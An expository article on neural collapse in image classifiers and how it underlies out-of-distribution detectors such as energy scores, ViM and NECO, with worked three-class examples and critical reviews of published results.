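# Neural collapse and out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

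## Neural collapse and the task of detecting unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes it learned in training. A network trained on ten classes, among them cats and ships, gives one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a house number, because it has no output for "none of these". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs, so that a system can reject them or hand them to a person instead of acting on a meaningless label. Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears inside many classifiers late in training, in which the network's internal representations of each class shrink towards a single point and the points for the different classes spread out as evenly as possible. An input from outside the training classes has no point of its own in this pattern, so a detector can use its position to identify it if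 it lands somewhere that training examples do not.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A deep classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn an input $x$ into a vector $h$, the feature, which often has several hundred entries. The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and from them it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

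$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to one for any input.

Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input comes from the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a much larger lead in probability.

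An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one that belongs to none of the trained classes, because the term could otherwise cover almost any change, such as a blurrier camera. It calls OOD inputs near-OOD if they differ from the training data only in what they show, and far-OOD, which is easier to detect, if they also look plainly different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the later release *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set because its images come from the same source but show different things. Most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD by this standard, so published averages tend to reflect performance on the easier cases.

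A detector assigns each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. In the convention of *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023), the detector accepts $x$ as ID if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Because the OOD inputs aren't known in advance, the threshold has to be chosen from ID data alone, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

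FPR95, the first of two standard measures, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold. A lower value is better. For example, if a test uses 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the threshold that accepts 950 of the ID inputs also accepts 295 of the OOD inputs, FPR95 is 29.5%. The detector then correctly rejects 705 OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 50 ID inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. With ID scores of 3 and 5 and OOD scores of 1 and 4, the ID score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

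### Baseline scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in the same paper that reported the 91% figure. The noise images received high probabilities, but real digits usually received higher ones, so the score is still useful for ranking inputs even though it is misleading as a probability. AUROC was 90% for digits against that noise and 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes.

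Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. One remedy is to skip softmax and use the maximum logit, $\max_c z_c$. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this beat earlier methods on high-resolution images with hundreds of classes.

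The other remedy is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c / T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Detectors use $-E$, so that ID inputs score higher. The link to softmax is exact. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x) + \max_c z_c$. For ID inputs the first term tends to be lower and the second higher, so adding them cancels part of the very difference a detector needs. One pair of images in the paper shows the effect. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN, a dataset of street-view digits, received maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

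Later work describes the same pattern in the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits, but that OOD logits have a lower peak and higher values for the other classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, likewise attributes the energy score's advantage to the magnitude that softmax normalises away.

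On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues reduced average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% by scoring inputs with energy instead of maximum softmax probability. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% while AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%. A method can improve one measure and worsen the other because FPR95 depends on a single threshold near the bottom of the ID scores, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

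All three baselines are post-hoc detectors, meaning they compute a score from a trained classifier without changing how it is trained. They use only the $C$ logits. The network computes these logits from a feature vector that usually has many more entries than there are classes, and neural collapse describes how a trained network arranges these feature vectors.

### What happens after training error reaches zero

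Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered and named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 classifiers, using three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training examples. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), long after most networks had begun classifying nearly every training image correctly.

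Papyan and colleagues call the late stretch of training, when the training error is already zero, the terminal phase. The loss is still positive because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly one, so the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights. They tracked how these adjustments affected the features and found four changes that happened together. Here $h_{i,c}$ is the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the class mean (the average of those features) and $\mu_G$ is the global mean over all classes.

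NC1 is variability collapse. The features of each class converge on their class mean, so the within-class covariance vanishes:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top \to 0.$$

$\Sigma_W$ would also shrink if all features became shorter, so researchers measure it relative to $\Sigma_B$, the covariance of the class means around the global mean. The usual measure is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also works for matrices without full rank.

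NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. Measured from the global mean, they become equally long and equally far apart in angle. Write $\tilde{\mu}_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ for the centred mean of class $c$. For every pair of different classes $c$ and $c'$,

$$\|\tilde{\mu}_c\|_2 - \|\tilde{\mu}_{c'}\|_2 \to 0, \qquad \cos(\tilde{\mu}_c,\, \tilde{\mu}_{c'}) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

A set of $C$ vectors of equal length with this cosine between every pair is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF.

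The widest equal spacing of $C$ unit vectors has a pairwise cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. If every pairwise cosine equals $a$, the squared length of the vectors' sum is $C + C(C-1)a$. This cannot be negative, so $a \geq -1/(C-1)$, with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means of balanced classes always sum to zero, so their pairwise cosines must equal $-1/(C-1)$ once their lengths and angles are equal. NC2 is surprising because the lengths and angles do become equal, even though some real classes look much more alike than others.

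NC3, self-duality, ties the last layer to the features. Each class weight vector comes to point in the direction of its own centred class mean:

$$\cos(w_c,\, \tilde{\mu}_c) \to 1.$$

Equivalently, the difference between the two vectors vanishes once both are scaled to unit length.

NC4 is a simplification of the decision rule. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean lies nearest to the feature:

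$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|_2.$$

NC4 follows most simply from NC2 and NC3 when the global mean is zero and the biases are equal. The squared distance from $h$ to $\mu_c$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c + \|\mu_c\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest $h \cdot \mu_c$. By NC3, that class also has the largest logit. Papyan and colleagues proved more generally that once NC1 and NC2 hold, the best linear classifier on the features must satisfy NC3 and NC4.

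They also argued that collapse is good for the network. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch of zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of their 21 pairings of dataset and network. But the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, and two of the three falls were on ImageNet, the hardest dataset.

### Why collapse arises, and when it weakens

The standard explanation of neural collapse ignores most of the network and treats the feature of each training example as a free variable, which the optimiser can place anywhere. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed this model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The justification is that a very large network can produce almost any set of features for its training inputs. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) analysed a version close to ordinary practice,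 with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) and weight decay, a penalty on the squared lengths of features and weights. They proved that with balanced classes, and at least as many feature dimensions as classes, every global minimum is a simplex ETF with the features of each class aligned with its weight vector. With more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima where training could get stuck.

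With the last layer fixed, the loss and the penalty are the same function of the feature for every example of a class. That function has a single minimum, so all examples of the class have the same optimal feature, which gives NC1. A feature component orthogonal to all the weight vectors changes no logit, so it adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. Training features therefore have no such component at the optimum.

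The theorem's conditions also indicate when collapse should weaken. When some classes have far more examples than others, the symmetry breaks. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) used a closely related model to predict a distortion they call Minority Collapse, which limits performance on the rare classes. They then confirmed it in trained networks. Stopping training early leaves collapse incomplete, although Liu and Qin found that the trend toward collapse was visible well before training ended. By epoch 50 of training a CIFAR-10 network, the features of ID test images already aligned more closely with the weight vectors than the features of house-number images did.

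Neural collapse also depends, less obviously, on the choice of optimiser. Zhu and colleagues obtained collapse with three optimisers and concluded that it does not depend on the training algorithm. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out about 3,900 training runs and found that Adam, one of those three optimisers, leads to collapse but AdamW, a close relative, does not. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

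Zhao and colleagues showed the failure using a necessary condition, that the class weight vectors must sum to zero if NC2 and NC3 hold. Under AdamW, the sum grew during training. In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the distance from NC3 ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW, but AdamW still reduced the NC1 measure by 97% from its starting value. A network can therefore have tight clusters without the full symmetric arrangement, so a detector that relies on the clusters may work where one that relies on exact angles does not. AdamW is also commonly used to train language models, where collapse is a separate question.

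### Three classes in three dimensions

A small example makes the geometry concrete. Take three classes, features with three entries, a global mean of zero, no biases, and the weight vectors

$$w_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866,\ 0), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866,\ 0).$$

Each vector has length 1, since $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$. The cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $-0.5$, as is the cosine between $w_1$ and $w_3$. The cosine between $w_2$ and $w_3$ is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. All three cosines equal $-1/(C-1)$ for $C = 3$, so the vectors form a simplex ETF in a plane, with 120 degrees between each pair.

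They also sum to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two, and they span only the plane of the first two axes, leaving the third unused. In general, the weight vectors of $C$ collapsed classes span a class subspace of $C - 1$ dimensions, and the rest of the feature space plays no part in classification. Zhu and colleagues give typical sizes. A ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, so full collapse would use nine dimensions and leave 503 empty. For ImageNet, with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes, 1,049 would be empty.

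By NC1 and NC3, every training feature of class 1 lies at the same point along $w_1$. Suppose that point is $(8, 0, 0)$. Here are the baseline scores for this feature and three others.

| Feature | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 0, 0) | 8, −4, −4 | 1.000 | 8 | 8.00 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (4, 0, 5) | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 4 | 4.00 |
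| (0, 0, 5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.10 |

The top two rows show the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number. Halving the feature hardly changes the softmax probability but halves the other two scores. The third row has a large component along the unused axis, yet its scores are identical to those in the row above. No detector that uses only the logits can distinguish $(4, 0, 5)$ from $(4, 0, 0)$, even though no training feature in a collapsed network lies near $(4, 0, 5)$.

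In many real networks, the feature layers end with a function that sets negative entries to zero, so the global mean of the features is not zero. The simplex ETF appears only after subtracting that mean.

### From training data to unfamiliar inputs

NC1 to NC3 describe only training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the pattern extends even to new inputs from the same distribution. They trained networks to almost zero loss on five image datasets and measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, separately for training and test images. This relative spread became very small on the training images in many settings, but on the test images it levelled off at a clearly larger value in every setting they tried.

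Complete collapse on test data is implausible. If a network collapsed every test image onto the correct class mean whatever the size of its training set, ten training examples would be enough for the best possible classifier. In practice, more data helps. When Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became tighter, while the training features at the end of training became slightly looser. A new input from a familiar class should therefore land near its class mean but not exactly on it, and any detector has to allow for that scatter.

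The four properties imply nothing about OOD inputs. The unconstrained features model shows this clearly, because it defines features only for the training examples. In the three-class example, an outlier could land at $(0, 0, 5)$, where it would be easy to notice, or at $(8, 0, 0)$, the mean of class 1, and NC1 to NC4 would hold equally well in both cases. NC4 only specifies which class the network would assign to the outlier.

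Using collapse for detection therefore requires a further assumption about where a network puts inputs unlike any it was trained on. Liu and Qin suppose that OOD features stay shorter and less aligned with the weight vectors, since training never pushed them outwards. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) propose a fifth property, NC5, by which the average OOD feature becomes orthogonal to every class mean. Neither assumption follows from the theory of collapse, so both need support from measurements on OOD data.

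## Scoring an input by how much of it lies in the class subspace

NC5 suggests flagging an input as out-of-distribution when only a small share of its feature lies in the class subspace. Researchers were measuring that share before anyone proposed NC5, because in many classifiers part of every feature has no effect on the last layer's output.

### The part the last layer ignores

Stack the class weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, so that the logits are $z = Wh + b$. Every feature splits in exactly one way into

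$$h = h^{\parallel} + h^{\perp},$$

where $h^{\parallel}$ lies in the class subspace and $h^{\perp}$ is orthogonal to every weight vector, so that $Wh^{\perp} = 0$. In the three-class example, $(4, 0, 5)$ splits into $(4, 0, 0)$, which determines the logits, and $(0, 0, 5)$, which the last layer ignores.

A detector can use the length of the ignored part or the ratio $\|h^{\parallel}\| / \|h\|$, which is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the class subspace. The ratio is 1 for a feature inside the subspace and 0 for one orthogonal to it, and it stays the same when the feature is rescaled. For $(4, 0, 5)$, the ignored part has length 5 and the ratio is $4/\sqrt{41}$, or about 0.62. For the training features of a fully collapsed network with a global mean of zero, the ratio is 1.

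### NuSA and ViM

The ratio first appeared in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), as a response to a way of fooling networks. They pointed out that heavy noise can leave a network's output unchanged even when a person would reject the image at once, provided the noise only reaches the null space of some layer. The null space is the set of vectors that the layer's weight matrix $W$ maps to zero. Their method, NuSA, computes the ratio with the projection matrix $W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W$ and flags inputs with a low ratio.

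Cook and colleagues added the NuSA ratio, summed over the fully connected layers, to the training loss, so the original method was not a post-hoc detector. Minimizing the loss as printed would lower the ratio for training data, but the test rule accepts inputs with a high ratio, so the sign is probably a misprint. They tested the method with a small network that took its inputs from a larger image classifier, using some CIFAR-10 classes as known and the others as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways to choose five known classes, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including simple distance to the nearest training examples. Even these results came from a generous test, because the larger classifier had trained on all ten classes and had already learned to tell the supposed outliers apart.

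Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used the length of the ignored part instead, and combined it with the logits. They first move the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear. They then find the directions in which the training features are largest, keep a fixed number of them as a "principal space", and call the length of whatever lies outside it the residual, $R(x)$. A long residual indicates an outlier, but lengths and logits have different scales. ViM therefore multiplies the residual by a constant,

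$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c z_c(x_i)}{\sum_i R(x_i)},$$

where the sums run over training examples. The result, $\alpha R(x)$, serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class for outliers, and its softmax probability is the score:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha R(x)}}{e^{\alpha R(x)} + \sum_c e^{z_c}}.$$

A higher ViM score means that the input is more likely to be OOD. With $\alpha = 1$ and the class subspace as the principal space, $(4, 0, 0)$ scores 0.02 and $(4, 0, 5)$ scores 0.73, so ViM separates the pair that the baselines could not. Ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by $\alpha R(x) + E(x)$, the scaled residual plus the energy. The scaling depends on collapse being incomplete, because the denominator of $\alpha$ would be zero if every training feature lay inside the principal space.

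Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets. Average AUROC was 78.48% for energy, 84.14% for the residual and 90.91% for ViM. On images of textures, the residual reached 97.66%, while no score based on logits or probabilities exceeded 86.92%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the residual did worse than energy, at 76.76% against 84.47%. Wang and colleagues link this to the lengths of the residuals, which averaged 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, so the features of some kinds of unfamiliar image evidently lie much closer to the principal space than those of others.

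### Orthogonality to the class means

Ben Ammar and colleagues turned the observation about ignored directions into a claim about training. Let $\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}$ be the average feature of an OOD dataset. NC5 holds that for every class $c$, as training continues,

$$\frac{\mu_c \cdot \mu_G^{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|_2 \, \|\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}\|_2} \to 0.$$

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the class mean and the OOD mean. To follow it during training, they average its absolute value over the classes and call the result OrthoDev, the deviation from orthogonality:

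$$\mathrm{OrthoDev} = \mathrm{Avg}_c \left| \frac{\mu_c \cdot \mu_G^{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|_2 \, \|\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}\|_2} \right|.$$

In the three-class example, an OOD mean of $(3, 0, 4)$ has cosines of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 with the class means, so OrthoDev is 0.4. The absolute value is necessary because the cosines with a simplex ETF always add up to zero. But it is applied only after the OOD features are averaged, so positive and negative values from different inputs can still cancel.

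In the main experiment, Ben Ammar and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, for 6,000 steps of 128 images. They saved both networks at regular intervals and measured OrthoDev against CIFAR-100 and SVHN. OrthoDev converged to low values in both networks, and did the same when they trained on CIFAR-100. The ViT's values were much lower than the ResNet's.

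Pretraining and high dimensionality complicate the comparison between the networks. The ViT had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, so its training data probably included things resembling many of the "unfamiliar" images. When Ben Ammar and colleagues later adapted such a ViT to ImageNet, OrthoDev started at no more than about 0.2 and fell only slightly. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 without this pretraining ended with a slightly higher OrthoDev. Near-orthogonality is also normal in high dimensions. Two random directions in the ViT's 768-dimensional feature space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. A low final OrthoDev is therefore weak evidence for NC5, and a fall during training is better evidence.

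### How NECO computes its score

NECO, the detector that Ben Ammar and colleagues built on NC5, uses the same ratio as NuSA but estimates the subspace from training features instead of weights. It has four steps:

1. Run the whole training set through the finished classifier and collect the features.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the features vary most. Keep the first $d$ of them as the rows of a matrix $P$.
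3. For a new input with feature $h$, compute the ratio $\|Ph\| / \|h\|$.
4. Multiply the ratio by the maximum logit, and accept the input as ID if the product is above the threshold.

In a fully collapsed network, the features vary only between class means, so the first $C - 1$ components span the class subspace. If the global mean is also zero, NECO's ratio equals NuSA's.

The fourth step has little to do with orthogonality. Ben Ammar and colleagues argue that the ratio needs calibrating because the last representation of a vision transformer is hard to interpret as a set of features, and that the maximum logit adds information about the classes. Also, a simplex ETF for ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions and this ViT has 768, so the full pattern cannot form.

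The three-class example shows another benefit of the maximum logit. The ratio ignores length, so it gives a very short feature the same value as a training feature in the same direction, but the maximum logit differs between the two.

| Feature | Ratio | Maximum logit | NECO score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 8 | 8.00 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| (4, 0, 5) | 0.62 | 4 | 2.50 |
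| (0.1, 0.2, 1) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| (0.5, 0.866, 0) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| (8, 13.86, 0) | 1.00 | 8 | 8.00 |

The ratio alone detects $(0.1, 0.2, 1)$, which lies mostly along the unused axis, but misses $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$, which lies inside the class subspace, halfway between the directions of classes 1 and 2. Multiplying by the maximum logit makes the second feature detectable, but only because it is short. The feature in the last row has the same direction but is sixteen times longer, and its NECO score equals that of a class 1 training feature. The maximum softmax probability would easily flag it, since the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the two classes.

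### A theorem about the average outlier

Ben Ammar and colleagues support NECO with a theorem about the ratio. If a network satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC5, then for some number of components $d$, much smaller than the number of feature dimensions, the ratio is zero for the mean OOD feature $\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}$ and non-zero for every ID input with a non-zero feature.

The first half of the theorem has a short proof. If the class means span the subspace, a vector orthogonal to all of them is orthogonal to the whole subspace, so its projection is zero. The published proof is longer and relies on a false lemma, which states that PCA projection keeps any two orthogonal vectors orthogonal. For example, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ are orthogonal, but projecting them onto the first two axes gives $(1, 0, 0)$ for both. The error comes from treating the projection $P$ as invertible, although it discards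 dimensions. The claim about the OOD mean still holds without the lemma. The second half of the theorem is weak even where it holds, because it only guarantees that the ratio is not zero, and the ratio could still be as small as 0.001.

A larger limitation, which Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem concerns the mean of the OOD features, while a detector scores each input separately. Take two outliers in the three-class example, $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(-5, 0, 1)$. Their mean, $(0, 0, 1)$, is orthogonal to every class mean, so NC5 holds exactly and the mean has a ratio of zero. Yet each outlier has a ratio of $5/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.98, which is close to that of a training example.

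A standard identity shows what is missing. Over an OOD dataset with feature covariance $\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}$, the average squared length of the projection is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ph\|^2 = \|P\mu_G^{\text{OOD}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(P\,\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}\,P^\top).$$

NC5 makes the first term zero. The second term is the spread of the OOD features within the class subspace, which NC5 does not limit. For the two outliers above, the first term is 0 and the second is 25.

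To close the gap, Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that OOD inputs form their own cluster, orthogonal to the classes. When they treated each OOD dataset as one extra class, the measure of unequal angles in NC2 still levelled off below 0.10. But that measure also uses only means. They also found that the NC1 measure, applied to the classes within an OOD dataset, stayed high or grew during training. They interpret this as the OOD classes merging into a single group. A high NC1 value also means that OOD features scatter widely relative to the distances between their class means, and the theorem does not cover that scatter.

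Plots of individual features provide better evidence. In a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the ID classes form separate clusters on the first two principal components, while images from several OOD datasets gather around the origin. NECO relies on this pattern, although the plot covers only two of the nine dimensions that ten collapsed classes would occupy. For the ViT, NECO scores separate CIFAR-10 almost perfectly from SVHN, but the scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap considerably, especially with ResNet-18.

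### Features that cannot be negative

NC2 and NC3 describe class means after subtracting the global mean, but NC5 uses the class means as they are. Liu and Qin also subtract the mean training feature before comparing features with weight vectors. Whether to subtract the mean matters for networks such as ResNet-18, whose features pass through a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero.

ReLU features have no negative entries, so neither do the class means, and the inner product $\mu_c \cdot h$ is never negative. Under exact NC5, this product would average to zero over the OOD inputs, so it would have to be zero for every one of them. The cancellation in the previous example would then be impossible, and each OOD input could activate only entries that are zero in every class mean.

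That would be a strong guarantee, but the condition is hard to meet because ordinary training doesn't reserve a set of entries for outliers. This may partly explain why OrthoDev stays higher in ResNet-18 than in the ViT, whose features can have either sign.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows theoretically that, for a certain kind of well-separated data, the uncentred class means become orthogonal instead of reaching the widest possible spacing, and the weights align with the means only after the global mean is subtracted. Orthogonal means can still form a simplex ETF after centring. For example, the class means $(6, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 6, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 6, 0)$ are orthogonal. Subtracting their global mean, $(2, 2, 2, 0)$, leaves vectors with pairwise cosines of −0.5, which form a simplex ETF.

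An outlier at $(2, 2, 2, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.58 with every class mean, so NC5 fails badly. But the outlier is orthogonal to every centred class mean, and PCA finds only those centred directions because it measures variation around the global mean. The outlier's NECO ratio is therefore 0, compared with 0.82 for a training feature, which shows that NECO can work even when NC5 does not hold. NECO needs individual OOD features to have little length along the centred class means. Unlike NC5, this requirement applies to every input and allows a large component along the global mean.

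### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested NECO on ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets: textures, iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places365, and ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool detectors. The table gives the average FPR95 for four networks. SwinV2 and DeiT are other vision transformers, and ResNet-50 is a larger version of ResNet-18.

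| Network | Maximum logit | ViM | NECO's ratio alone | NECO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.13 | 29.46 | 33.77 | 27.51 |
| SwinV2 | 67.18 | 69.82 | 62.38 | 59.19 |
| DeiT | 67.52 | 81.83 | 88.76 | 63.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15 | 76.59 | 84.83 | 71.36 |

On ViT-B/16, NECO had the lowest average FPR95 of the methods compared, with ViM second. NECO improved on the maximum logit by 5.62 percentage points on the ViT and 7.99 on SwinV2. The ratio alone was slightly worse than the maximum logit on the ViT, so the gain there came from combining two scores that fail on different images. On iNaturalist, the ratio wrongly accepted 1.47% of OOD images and the maximum logit 5.72%. On textures, the ratio wrongly accepted 46.96%, the maximum logit 36.90%, and the product of the two 32.44%.

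Results were weaker on DeiT, where the ratio alone had an average AUROC of 60.10%, not far above chance. Multiplying the ratio by the maximum logit raised this to 77.44%, still below four other methods, including the maximum softmax probability at 79.05%. However, NECO had the best average FPR95 on DeiT. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training procedure may hinder collapse because the network learns partly by imitating another network. On ResNet-50, NECO ranked third on both measures.

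The CIFAR results depend on both the network and the kind of outlier. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO reached an AUROC of 88.57% against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 77.24% for the maximum logit. Against CIFAR-10, a near-OOD dataset, NECO scored only 70.26%, below the maximum logit's 75.44%. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the lower score to labels shared between the two datasets. The classes are distinct, but many are closely related, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 truck probably activates many of the same features as the vehicles in CIFAR-100, and so lies largely inside the class subspace.

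The same pair of datasets caused no such problem with a ViT, where NECO scored 95.17% and the maximum logit 92.81%. This fits a broader pattern reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). Scores based on reconstruction and residuals tended to do best on fine-tuned vision transformers, while scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD inputs on convolutional networks such as ResNet.

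NECO's margins over its rivals are probably somewhat inflated. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of components $d$ separately for each OOD test set, taking the value that gave the lowest FPR95 on that set. For the ImageNet ViT, $d$ ranged from 140 for ImageNet-O to 490 for iNaturalist. A deployed detector could not be tuned this way, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear. Ben Ammar and colleagues also tuned some of the competing methods, but they gave ViM a fixed dimension on this network, and NECO led it by only 1.95 points. Using a single $d$ might lower NECO's performance only slightly, since they report that performance changes little once $d$ is large enough. They suggest keeping enough components to explain at least 90% of the variance in the training features.

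The chosen values of $d$ also indicate how far these networks are from full collapse. Under full collapse, the class subspace would have nine dimensions for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 for one trained on CIFAR-100. The best values of $d$ were 130 and 250 for the CIFAR-10 network, and 470 out of 512 for the CIFAR-100 network when tested on SVHN. With $d = 470$, the ratio measures how little of a feature lies in the 42 directions in which training features vary least. This helps identify outliers, but it is much closer to ViM's residual than to a test of whether an input lies in the class subspace.

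The test images limit what any method can achieve. Wang and colleagues warned that widely used selections from SUN and Places contain many images that are indistinguishable from in-distribution images. A detector may be right to accept these, but FPR95 counts each accepted image as an error.

### Later measurements of NC5

Ben Ammar and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 assumes NC5, but later measurements of that property have been less favourable than their own. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) report that OrthoDev rarely converges to zero in practice, and that training with a high softmax temperature lowers it.

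A temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before softmax. When $T$ is large, the network starts out giving all classes nearly equal probabilities and must produce much larger logits to fit the labels. Masarczyk and colleagues show that this growth concentrates in a few directions, so the network ends up using fewer dimensions. They found the same effect in networks whose logits started small for other reasons. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's logits occupied 99 dimensions, as collapse predicts, while the modified network's occupied only 59.

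With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the change raised NECO's AUROC from 63.66% to 77.04% on ResNet-18 and from 62.36% to 76.37% on ResNet-34. The ViT's AUROC was already high and rose less, from 92.38% to 93.96%. The change also made the features worse for classifying images from other datasets, which adds to the wider evidence against tight collapse.

These experiments support the link between OrthoDev and NECO's performance but weaken the link between OrthoDev and neural collapse. A network that uses only 59 dimensions for 100 classes cannot satisfy NC2, yet NECO performed better with it, possibly because a smaller class subspace leaves more directions for outliers to occupy. That cannot fully explain the improvement, because on CIFAR-10 the modified ResNet-18 still used nine dimensions and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 77.75% to 87.53%.

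Other work has found outliers where NC5 does not predict them. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) examined a network trained to give every class equal probability on a set of outliers. The features of new OOD images moved away from the ID features but stayed almost entirely in the same subspace, so the paper's method pushes outliers out of that subspace during training. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failures on structurally simple inputs to the compression that collapse produces. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that methods such as NECO assume too much about angles, and instead separates ID from OOD inputs by the length of their features.

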